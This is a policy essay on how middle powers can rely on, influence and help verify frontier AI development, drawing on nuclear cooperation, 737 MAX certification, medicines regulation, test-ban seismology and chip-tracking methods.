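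The wartime promises did not last. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war, but Roosevelt told nobody in his government, and in 1945 American officials could not find their copy of the document. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which allowed the death penalty for anyone who gave restricted nuclear information to a foreign country, even an ally.

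In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own atomic bomb. The economy was in deep trouble, but the main economic ministers were not at the meeting. In 1949 the United States offered to make some of its bombs available if Britain cut back its programme. Britain would have had weapons sooner, but it refused to depend on another country for something so important and proposed a compromise. In February 1950 the Americans learned that Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, had spied for the Soviet Union, and the talks failed.

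Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen device, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one. Churchill's government decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb as well.

The programme also compromised safety. On 10 October 1957 a fire broke out in a reactor at Windscale, where Britain made plutonium for its bombs. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, worried that the accident would make the Americans doubt British expertise, so he had spare copies of the accident report destroyed. A follower that has to prove its competence to regain access has a reason to hide its failures.

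Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and their weapon scientists met in Washington at the end of August. In his *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower* (1958), Vance reported that the British had gone further than the Americans in describing the general state of their work. The Americans disclosed nine weapon designs and the British seven. One British scientist estimated that his side had gained two years of knowledge. A British bomb with a warhead based on an American design cost £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the earlier version.

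### Did capability buy back access?

The dates do not fit well with the simplest account of the new agreement, in which Britain showed that it could build a bomb alone and so the Americans had little left to protect. Britain had a working bomb from 1952, but in July 1956 the defence minister told Parliament that American law still ruled out sharing information on weapon design (Hansard, 1956). The agreement came nearly six years after the first British test.

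Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, fits the timing better. The Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957, and it shook American confidence. Six days later, Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower to suggest that their two countries pool their efforts, and before the end of the month Eisenhower had promised to ask Congress to change the law. Most histories date Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test to 8 November, too late to have prompted that promise.

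However, Britain had announced hydrogen bomb tests in May and June 1957. Norman Dombey and Eric Grove argued in *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* (London Review of Books, 1992) that none of the 1957 tests involved a true hydrogen bomb and that the first came in April 1958. Whichever date is right, Eisenhower made his promise before Britain tested a true hydrogen bomb, though he may have thought Britain was further along than it was.

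Capability seems to have mattered more for what Britain received. Dombey and Grove describe a meeting in autumn 1957 at which British scientists presented their work while the Americans only listened. The designs Britain had already tested made little impression, but the Americans were impressed by an untested design for a two-stage hydrogen bomb because it meant the British had independently worked out the principle behind the American weapon. Dombey and Grove believe that without that design, the United States would have shared only designs for atomic weapons. Their account rests partly on what participants remembered decades later.

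The new law partly supports their argument. Congress allowed the exchange of weapon designs only with allies that had made substantial progress of their own, and only Britain qualified. This condition also appears in the preamble to the UK and US governments' *Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense* (2014 text). Eisenhower had wanted more freedom to cooperate with all of America's NATO allies. His secretary of state told Macmillan that the amendments were satisfactory "though not quite what we had wanted", according to Dale's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

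The United States did not treat France like Britain, even after France had built a bomb. France had exploded two in the Sahara by April 1960, but *Sharing Atom Secrets*, a newspaper report from that month in Papers Past, describes a feeling in Washington that this did not entitle France to what Britain received. France was also refusing to let the United States store nuclear weapons on its territory without a French veto over their use. In 1961 the president sent Congress an agreement with France similar to those with Greece and Turkey, which had no bombs. French scientists were less advanced in 1960 than the British had been in 1958, so it is hard to separate the technical reasons for the difference in treatment from the political ones.

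Britain also had friends in Washington. British officials told the historian John Baylis that many American scientists, officials and politicians thought the 1946 law was a mistake and worked to get it repealed. Their support and Sputnik probably explain why the law changed when it did, but Britain's own work better explains why it was the only ally to get weapon designs.

Britain had to maintain its own nuclear capability to keep its access to American support. NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) quotes a British memo on the years from 1963 to 1971, when Britain stopped testing and the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters". Each government can still refuse to share anything it considers an unreasonable risk. Britain also needs American consent to pass on what it has learned from the United States, which made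 nuclear cooperation with France difficult. The arrangement gave the United States considerable power over British policy, even though Britain had wanted the hydrogen bomb partly to influence American policy.

A national AI model well behind the frontier would be more like Britain's 1952 bomb than its two-stage design of 1957. It would be useful in an emergency but would give the leader little reason to share anything. The British testers who find faults that American companies have missed are a closer parallel to the 1957 design.

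### The Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer's home regulator certifies the design of a new airliner. Other regulators then validate the certificate by checking selected points rather than repeating all the work. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month.

EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains how a dangerous system passed European review. European staff concentrated on the main novelties they had heard about, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and nobody had adequately told them that software called MCAS was new or critical. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament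 that the agency's part in American projects had shrunk steadily under a 2011 agreement, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual so that pilots would know how to respond. EASA endorsed the order the same day, and airlines kept flying the model. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

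This time other regulators acted before the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, while the FAA was still telling foreign authorities about planned improvements. Europe followed on 12 March and also banned foreign airlines from flying the aircraft there. Canada and the United States acted on 13 March. EASA did not yet have a full explanation of the second crash, but it had evidence that the two accidents were similar, and it had the legal power to stop flights.

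Clearing the aircraft to fly again took far more work. For more than twenty months, EASA reviewed Boeing's corrections and looked for similar weaknesses elsewhere in the flight controls, using its own test pilots. It found several problems beyond the original fault:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Damage to one bundle of wires could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, without a command | Separate the wires before the aircraft returned to service |
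| Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures affected certain high-precision approaches, and EASA's own tests gave unsatisfactory results | Ban those approaches in Europe |
| Boeing lacked evidence that pilots would recognise certain autopilot problems within half a second | Allow a full second when setting the lowest height for using the autopilot |
| The procedure for unreliable airspeed readings overloaded pilots | Rewrite the procedure and train pilots in it |

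The original certification should have eliminated the wiring problem, so the American review had weaknesses beyond MCAS. EASA also concluded that the faults in Boeing's methods were not isolated.

AirInsight's *EASA endorses FAA modifications, adding only minor additional restrictions* is less flattering to EASA, noting that the European and American aircraft would be technically identical. EASA had suggested a third sensor, which the FAA opposed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe lifts safety ban on Boeing 737 MAX jet* (2021). EASA later accepted that no rule required one, according to FlightGlobal, and Boeing agreed to make the two-sensor system more robust, first in a later model and then in existing aircraft. But the two agencies worked on the corrections together, so European findings could have changed the American version too, which makes the final differences a poor measure of what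 EASA contributed.

Even EASA depended on others for some of its work. It needed Boeing's engineering simulator, and when the pandemic limited access, it relied partly on other regulators' tests of one type of failure. The United States lifted its ban in November 2020. Europe and Britain, which had recently left EASA, both lifted theirs on 27 January 2021. Engineering News' *Boeing 737 MAX cleared to return to service by European aviation regulators* notes that the British regulator had used detailed information from the American and European regulators.

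### Medicines

The World Health Organization calls this kind of borrowing reliance. Under its 2021 guidance, a regulator practising reliance gives significant weight to another trusted body's assessment but stays responsible for its own decision. Reliance differs from recognition, in which a regulator accepts the other body's decision. A regulator practising reliance still has to check that the product is the same and that the other country's conclusions suit its own patients and health system. For example, a vaccine that needs very cold storage may suit Switzerland but not a country with few freezers.

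In the Access Consortium, medium-sized regulators share the work of assessing new medicines instead of following one leader. Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland founded it in 2007, and Britain joined in 2020. A company that wants to sell a new medicine sends the same application to at least two of the five. One agency might assess how the company makes the medicine, another the animal studies and a third the clinical trials. The agencies comment on each other's drafts and send the company a joint list of questions. Each then decides separately, so one can refuse a medicine that the others approve.

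The time saved is easier to see in official targets than in results. Britain introduced a procedure in 2024 for medicines that a trusted foreign regulator has already approved. Its regulator aims to decide within 60 days if the approval is recent and the case is simple, or within 110 days if the case is more complicated. A full British review can take 210 days. These targets exclude the time a company spends answering questions. In 2018 Australia and Canada approved the prostate cancer drug apalutamide, the first new medicine they had assessed together, about five months after the United States did. That was quick, but it does not show how long two separate reviews would have taken.

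There is less evidence on errors. When the American and European agencies compared their decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016, they found that they had agreed on more than 90%. A second full review therefore seldom changes the outcome, but it can matter a lot when it does. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety, although it was already on sale in West Germany and Britain. The manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany the next year, after doctors had linked it to severe birth defects.

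Sharing a review can also spread a mistake. Suppose an agency misses a serious flaw in 10% of the applications that have one. If a second agency checks the work independently and just as thoroughly, both will miss the flaw 1% of the time. If it mostly trusts the first and catches only half of what the first missed, the flaw gets through in every participating country 5% of the time. With five separate reviews, each country would have a 10% chance of missing the flaw, but at least one agency would almost certainly notice it and could warn the rest. Nobody seems to publish how many errors the Access agencies find in each other's drafts, so it is hard to know which case is closer to the truth.

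### What each follower had to do alone

Britain had to do the most, because the Americans shared weapon designs only after it had reproduced much of their work, which it could hardly afford to do at the time. Few countries could copy that approach, but nuclear expertise can be useful without a bomb. Sweden and Norway, for example, used theirs to help with verification.

Aviation and medicines regulators did not need to be able to build a product to refuse it. Refusal was their most basic ability, and it required legal power, some evidence and the courage to disagree with a larger country. China needed only a day to ground the 737 MAX. Diagnosing the aircraft's faults and judging the repairs was much harder, and EASA could do it only because it already had engineers and test pilots. A regulator that had lost those skills after years of trusting the FAA could have grounded the aircraft, but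 would have had to wait for someone else to determine when it was safe again.

Access members need specialists too, though they can divide the work on each application. An agency that only reviewed manufacturing would gradually lose the ability to judge its partners' work on clinical trials. The members therefore have a reason to take turns reviewing each part, even if specialising would be faster.

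### Where AI differs

Aircraft and medicines change slowly enough for long reviews. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, AI hacking capability would grow about nineteenfold in the twenty months that EASA spent reviewing the 737 MAX. By the end of such a review, followers could have caught up with the model under review, and its developer could have replaced it several times. Britain took even longer, twelve years, to regain access to American nuclear research. Relying on someone else's assessment is therefore more useful in AI than in medicine, but the assessment also goes out of date much sooner.

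The American government controlled the nuclear secrets it shared in 1958. Today's frontier models belong to private companies, so an agreement between governments would also need the companies' consent or a law compelling them. Boeing and the drug companies are private too, but they cannot sell their products until a public authority has approved them, whereas the US government's tests of AI models are voluntary. Foreign regulators relied on the FAA's certificate because it came from a legal process with published rules, and a favourable report from CAISI does not have the same standing.

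Outsiders can also investigate failures more easily in the older industries. After an air crash, international rules let other countries take part in the inquiry. Ethiopia asked EASA to join its investigation of the second crash, so European experts helped analyse the data. Medicines regulators pool reports of side effects through the World Health Organization. Reporting of AI incidents is less consistent, and a foreign government has no general right to examine a company's records after an incident. A regulator that relied on a bad assessment might therefore not find out until the same fault caused harm at home.

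Finally, a regulator can use another regulator's assessment only if it knows what was tested. Drug companies submit their evidence in a common format, and aviation authorities work from detailed certification rules. AI testers have not agreed on which tasks to set or what result is good enough. A government that read only CAISI's or only SaferAI's results on how GLM-5.2 handles hacking requests could therefore reach the wrong decision.

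## What leverage do followers have over the leaders' safety?

EASA could ground the 737 MAX because Boeing wanted to sell aircraft in Europe. A follower government has similar leverage over an AI developer if it can withhold something that the developer or its government wants, such as customers, chips or political support. A leader will usually meet a demand if

cost of meeting it < chance that the follower carries out its threat × damage if it does.

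If losing the European market would cost a developer €10 billion a year, and the developer sees a 5% chance that the EU would force it out, it would accept demands that cost up to €500 million a year. That would pay for a lot of testing and incident reporting, but probably not for delaying its best model by six months. A follower is also less likely to carry out a threat if it fears retaliation.

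### Market rules

The EU's AI Act imposes the strongest duties that any follower has placed on leaders. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code of Practice that spells out these duties. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The EU has since dropped the Commission's power to extend such a code to companies that have not signed it.

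For the rest of the world, it matters whether developers follow European rules only in Europe. Many companies applied EU privacy law everywhere because they had rebuilt their data systems to comply and saw no reason to run a second, weaker version. This is known as the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether it will happen with AI. One is that it won't, because developers can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to European customers, which costs little. The other is that it will, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost more than following the Code worldwide.

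Nobody seems to have measured how much the Act changed developers' practice outside Europe. This can't be determined from the companies' own documents, because OpenAI's governance framework covers Californian and European law together, and several leaders had safety frameworks before the EU required them. The Act probably made it harder for them to abandon these practices, but there is little evidence that it made them test more thoroughly. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht concedes that the Code's safety chapter implements the Act very effectively, but he doubts that it adds much to California's law.

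A developer can resist EU rules by keeping a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. The developer can also ask the US government for help. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American companies. The EU may have to weigh enforcing its safety rules against car exports or access to chips.

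### Twenty jurisdictions, few duties on developers

Other middle powers have written a great deal about general-purpose AI but have imposed few duties on the companies that build it. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, up to 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant documents. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction.

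Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

| Area | What the jurisdictions have written | What binds model developers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions | General duties in the EU and Korea |
| Testing and checking claims | 136 provisions in 16 jurisdictions, 6 of them binding | One duty in the EU and, on one reading, one in Korea |
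| Prohibitions | 127 prohibitions, 90 of them on particular uses | No prohibition sets a level of capability at which it applies |
| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions | Three duties, all in EU law |

The entry for Korea is uncertain because the paper's detailed findings say Korea requires developers to test, while its summary says only the EU does. Of the 136 testing provisions, 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on its findings. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with testing duties for developers, but none has passed.

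These counts cover what the documents require, and nobody checked whether companies comply. Schwab and colleagues also took their categories partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well, and left out defence. Even so, a developer that ignored every middle power outside the EU would currently break very few binding rules on model testing.

Governments can also set conditions as customers. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to pass checks before release and again after a major model update. It applies only to companies that sell to the government, so its influence depends on how much the government buys. A ministry that buys AI will probably care most about faults that affect its own work, such as leaks and errors. Someone would have to add tests for hidden goals or weapons knowledge to the required checks.

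### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

A chokepoint is a part of the AI supply chain that few suppliers control and that leaders cannot quickly replace. Several of the most important are in middle powers or Taiwan.

| Place | What its companies supply | What weakens a threat to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | Most of the machines go to Asia, and ASML makes their light source in California |
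| Taiwan | TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips | Taiwan relies on American military support, and TSMC is building factories in Arizona |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need | An American company, Micron, makes it too |
| Japan | Several companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography | Chipmakers can develop other suppliers, though it takes years |

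The effect of an embargo depends on which part of the supply chain it targets. Suppose the leader's stock of AI chips doubles every year and has just grown from 50 units to 100. If the leader received no new chips for a year, it would have 100 units instead of 200. If instead the chip factories received no new lithography machines, they might still make another 50 units, and the leader would have 150. Either embargo would slow the leader's growth, but neither would stop it from running the models it already has. A Dutch embargo on machines would also affect Taiwan and Korea before it affected any American developer.

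An embargo would also hurt the supplier. In 2025 TSMC earned about three quarters of its revenue from customers in North America, so an embargo would ruin TSMC's business and anger the country that Taiwan counts on for protection. Leicht calls using this leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks desperate governments might still try it. Several suppliers could act together to share the retaliation, but the United States could offer each a separate deal. If each of four countries independently had an 80% chance of turning down such an offer, the chance that all four would hold out would be 41%.

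Using a chokepoint also encourages the buyer to look for alternatives. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, and the Korean government and chipmakers spent heavily on other sources. By the time Japan lifted the controls in 2023, some of its suppliers had permanently lost business. TSMC or ASML would be much harder to replace than a chemical, so their leverage should last longer, but a threat would still give the United States a reason to spend whatever it took to replace them.

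So far, the United States has gained more from these chokepoints than the countries that hold them have. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely because of American pressure. Nobody has publicly used a chokepoint to demand safer AI. If a government threatened to withhold chips, it would probably ask for reliable access to the best models first, since losing access is a danger its voters can already see.

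A threat could make AI less safe. An embargo on American companies alone would help their Chinese rivals catch up, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader take more risks. To avoid this, the suppliers would have to restrict sales to both countries or set the same safety conditions for both.

### Summits and the Singapore Consensus

A follower gives up much less by using diplomacy than by imposing an embargo. A country that hosts a summit can put a subject on the agenda and propose wording that rivals would not accept from each other. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration about the dangers of advanced AI. Several companies also agreed to let governments test their models. At the Seoul summit the next year, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

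The Seoul promises are probably the best evidence that summits can change what developers do, although they mostly spread a practice that leading companies had already started. The promises were voluntary, and Anthropic has since loosened its framework without breaking any law.

The AI summits after Bletchley paid less attention to safety. Bletchley was called a "safety" summit, Paris in 2025 an "action" summit and New Delhi in 2026 an "impact" summit. According to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind chief urges smarter AI regulation*, 58 countries supported closer coordination in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* found that interest in significant regulation seemed to have declined. The summits had covered access and economic benefits from the start. Quartz reported that Britain announced a $100 million fund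 at Bletchley, supported by the United States and others, to help African countries share in the gains from AI.

Singapore took a more technical approach. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, who agreed on a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. The list covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It concentrates on areas where rivals can share their work because the work gives neither side much of an advantage. The Consensus does not bind any government or company, and it is hard to tell which research would have happened without it. But it was clearly about safety, and Singapore secured it without making threats.

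### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain is about to try something more ambitious. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, and wants the members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
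- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

UK AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain is offering the institute's expertise to other countries. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for an agreement at the summit in November 2027 but accepts that governments may need to introduce safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). At the recent pace of progress, the leading labs will have released several new generations of models before the 2027 summit.

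Burnham wants common international principles before a British AI law. This weakens his position, because he is asking other countries to let independent experts check developers when Britain can't require a developer to submit to a test. Waiting also lets any country that can block agreement in the G20 delay British legislation. If Parliament gave UK AISI a legal right to test models sold in Britain, Burnham could offer that law as an example to other countries and still enforce it if the talks failed.

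The United States is the most likely country to block an agreement. Trump rejects the global rules Burnham wants (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). In October he also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Yet a week earlier, he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The News International, *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). The two governments can evidently make small agreements on AI when it suits them, without a middle power taking part.

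Britain's precedent is Gordon Brown's G20 presidency, when he brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) summarises a Politico analysis that makes this comparison but also notes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and divisions within the British government. Brown was responding to a crisis that had already cost every member money. Chatham House (2026) argues that the political economy of AI makes coordination nearly impossible for now, and that governments should prepare to act after an AI crisis. On that view, the Manchester Compact could still be useful if it fails in 2027, because governments would have a text and some tested standards to use in a crisis.

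Even Britain divides its influence between safety and other aims. In his speech to the United Nations in September, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States as well as his G20 plan. According to a Danish report of the speech, B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), he said that the common principles should secure both "transparency and access". Days before he took office, British diplomats had assured American officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). By giving this assurance before the talks begin, Britain has already given up part of its leverage as a regulator.

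### Should middle powers try to steer the frontier?

Leicht thinks middle powers cannot steer frontier development and that safety advocates harm their own cause by asking them to try. His argument rests on four premises:

- The US government will not let other countries decide how American companies build AI, and developers can call on it whenever a foreign rule becomes a burden.
- Rules that use a large market to change behaviour abroad work best when few politicians are paying attention, and AI now gets a great deal of attention.
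- Open attempts to constrain the United States from outside make Americans more hostile to safety and to treaties.
- Governments stop listening to advocates who want to spend national influence on a global cause.

He would rather have safety advocates help middle powers adapt, for example by building defences against misuse. But he doesn't rule out that a middle power could influence AI development again after becoming strong by pursuing its own interests.

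Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals offering about $10 million, argues that middle powers have real leverage through their supply chains, capital, markets, diplomacy and talent, but that their time to use it is running out. As evidence, it cites the EU's AI Act, Britain's safety institute and the Singapore Consensus. The foundation expects AI that can automate AI research within a decade, probably built in the United States or China. It also wants to fund work on how middle powers could help those two countries coordinate, including by serving as neutral inspectors.

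An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that allies of the United States can ask for something in return for their chips and support, because the United States needs both to stay ahead of China. They could threaten to turn to China, ultimately by selling it chips and chipmaking equipment. The essay also suggests that allies demand a means of disabling American data centres, in case the United States breaks its word once it has superintelligence. It warns that allies who wait will have less to bargain with, because the United States will have pulled further ahead.

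Forethought mainly wants allies to demand access to frontier AI. If that fails, it wants them to insist that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help any country crush them. Forethought mentions pressure for a slowdown as a possible benefit, but thinks the United States might refuse to slow down. It also acknowledges that alerting middle powers to the stakes could speed up AI development. A reader who cares mainly about preventing accidents or loss of control could therefore reject the plan even if it would work.

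The evidence so far supports Leicht on coercion. No middle power has forced a leader to delay or redesign a frontier model for safety, and the mapping by Schwab and colleagues suggests that few could try under their present laws. Leicht's claim that outside pressure backfires is plausible but less certain, because he doesn't measure the effect and American hostility to foreign technology rules also has commercial causes.

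The Astralis Foundation is right that middle powers have influenced the leaders in smaller ways. Leading companies signed the Code of Practice, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that UK AISI found in GPT-5. In both cases, the companies gave up little and gained something, such as legal certainty or free expert testing. These cases show that middle powers have some influence over safety, but they don't show that the same countries could obtain a pause.

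Both sides expect followers' leverage to shrink. Leicht thinks politicians and companies have learned to resist foreign rules, while Forethought expects economic and military power to shift to the United States. The evidence that leverage is shrinking is stronger for market rules than for chokepoints, because the American government already fights foreign market rules but cannot yet replace Taiwan's factories. The two sides also disagree less in practice than it sounds, since Leicht advises the Astralis Foundation on its funding call and both want middle powers to strengthen their positions.

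A country with 1% of the world's population would get all the benefit of guaranteed access for its own hospitals and companies, but only about 1% of the benefit of a safer frontier model. Its government will therefore usually use its leverage to secure access, even when the world as a whole would gain more from a safety measure. Advocates can address this by choosing demands that serve both purposes. For example, early access for a country's own testers lets the government protect its own networks and gives the developer a chance to fix faults before anyone else encounters them.

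## Can followers help verify agreements between the leaders?

Followers can also influence the leaders by offering help with things they lack, such as a way to check each other. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to open the incident channel and to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November they agreed people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither government has explained how this will work. The two governments even name the subject differently in the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), where the American one is about "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, and the Chinese one is about "AI".

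A stricter agreement would need verification, which means checking that the parties keep their promises. Suppose the two countries agree not to train models above a certain size. American inspectors would want evidence from Chinese data centres, but China would fear the theft of its models or code. China would also distrust an American measuring device because it might send secrets to the United States, which would in turn distrust a Chinese device because it might hide violations. A usable device has to show whether the limit is being followed and reveal almost nothing else, and both sides have to be able to take it apart to inspect it.

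Some people in the industry want such tools soon. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Countries without nuclear weapons worked on a similar problem during the Cold War.

### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

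A nuclear test deep underground can contain its radioactive debris, but it still sends seismic waves through the earth. In the 1950s, the governments with the best seismic data also had a stake in how the data were interpreted. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that after the first fully contained American test, in 1957, officials announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 km away. They raised the figure to 3,700 km after scientists protested. The next year, experts met in Geneva to discuss a monitoring network. The Soviet side estimated that the network would leave about 20 unexplained events a year for inspectors to visit, and the American side estimated 100. Each estimate suited the government behind it, since the Soviet Union wanted few foreign inspectors and the United States wanted many.

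Sweden and Norway had seismologists of their own. Sweden's defence research establishment ran an array, or group of linked seismometers, at Hagfors. Norway built a much larger one, 110 km across, under a 1968 agreement with the United States. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, says the Americans paid for it because Norway's geology was good for recording Soviet tests. In 1985 NORSAR, the institute that ran the array, opened a small, cheaper one, and many other countries copied the design.

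By 1973 experts had been meeting in Geneva on and off for fifteen years. Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing, and Sweden proposed a standing group. The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976, with American and Soviet members. Swedes chaired it and a Norwegian was its scientific secretary. Its job was to design a network of stations, a way to send their data, and centres to analyse the data. It did not discuss whether to ban nuclear tests.

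The group then tested its design. In a 1984 trial, 37 countries sent short summaries of the signals they had recorded, such as arrival times and strengths, over the communication lines of the world's weather services. Centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm analysed them, according to *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*. A second trial, in 1991, added full recordings and a centre in Canberra. The third began in 1995 with a single prototype centre in Virginia, which listed nearly 100,000 events in five years. Most of the data came from natural earthquakes, so countries could practise without revealing anything about their weapons.

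Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, relying heavily on the group's results. The Norwegian array became the first certified station in the treaty's monitoring system, which has since detected all six North Korean tests. Under the treaty, each member state judges for itself whether an event was a violation, so a small country that wants an independent opinion still needs its own seismologists.

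### The UK-Norway Initiative

Since 2007, Britain and Norway have studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that a nuclear power had dismantled a warhead. The inspectors can't look inside the warhead, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping others build one.

The two countries together designed an information barrier, a device that turns a secret measurement into a yes or no. A detector measures the gamma rays coming from a sealed container, and a small computer compares them with what the declared material should emit. The device then shows a green or red light and deletes the data. Each country built one from ordinary electronic parts. Before the device is used, an inspector can ask the host to replace a part and then examine the one removed.

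Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. To avoid spreading real secrets, the countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear power "Torland", and the British, playing inspectors from "Luvania", followed a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt through several days of dismantlement. They marked their seals with glitter in glue, which sets in a random pattern that is hard to copy. The barrier gave a green light all four times, and the inspectors were highly confident that the declared object had gone through the declared process.

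The exercise also exposed weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered their hosts, so some had a chance to take measurements unsupervised. Most importantly, no measurement could prove that the object was a bomb of the declared type to begin with, which is known as the initialization problem. AI inspectors would face it too, because they might confirm that a data centre had trained the declared model without knowing whether it was the model the developer really cared about.

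A second exercise, held in 2010 at a British weapons establishment, went worse. The British hosts, who had been told to put security first, withheld building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The Norwegian inspectors left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process and could not work out an inspection strategy. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) concludes that both sides should settle detailed procedures long before inspectors arrive. Confidence was also fragile in a similar American-British exercise, according to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

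The partners have since tested the barrier on real plutonium, but they still call it a research tool. Sweden and the United States joined them in a four-country partnership, which held an exercise at a British air base in 2017, according to NTI, an American nonprofit.

### Counting chips and finding hidden sites

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that owners of AI chips have accurately declared how they use them, and that there are no undeclared uses. The survey covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

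Each country could start by declaring its chips and letting others compare the list with production and sales records. This would show how many chips a country has and where they are. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them, but existing chips are harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Better records could probably account for most of the rest, but perhaps a million would still be missing.

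A chip's location can also be checked from a distance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which trusted "landmark" servers send a chip a message and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can be at most 600 km away. The technology exists, but no export authority uses the method yet. An owner might try to cheat by moving the secret key that identifies the chip to a machine closer to the server.

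Undeclared chips don't respond to messages, so inspectors have to find the buildings that house them. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 such chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if the owner is hiding the site.

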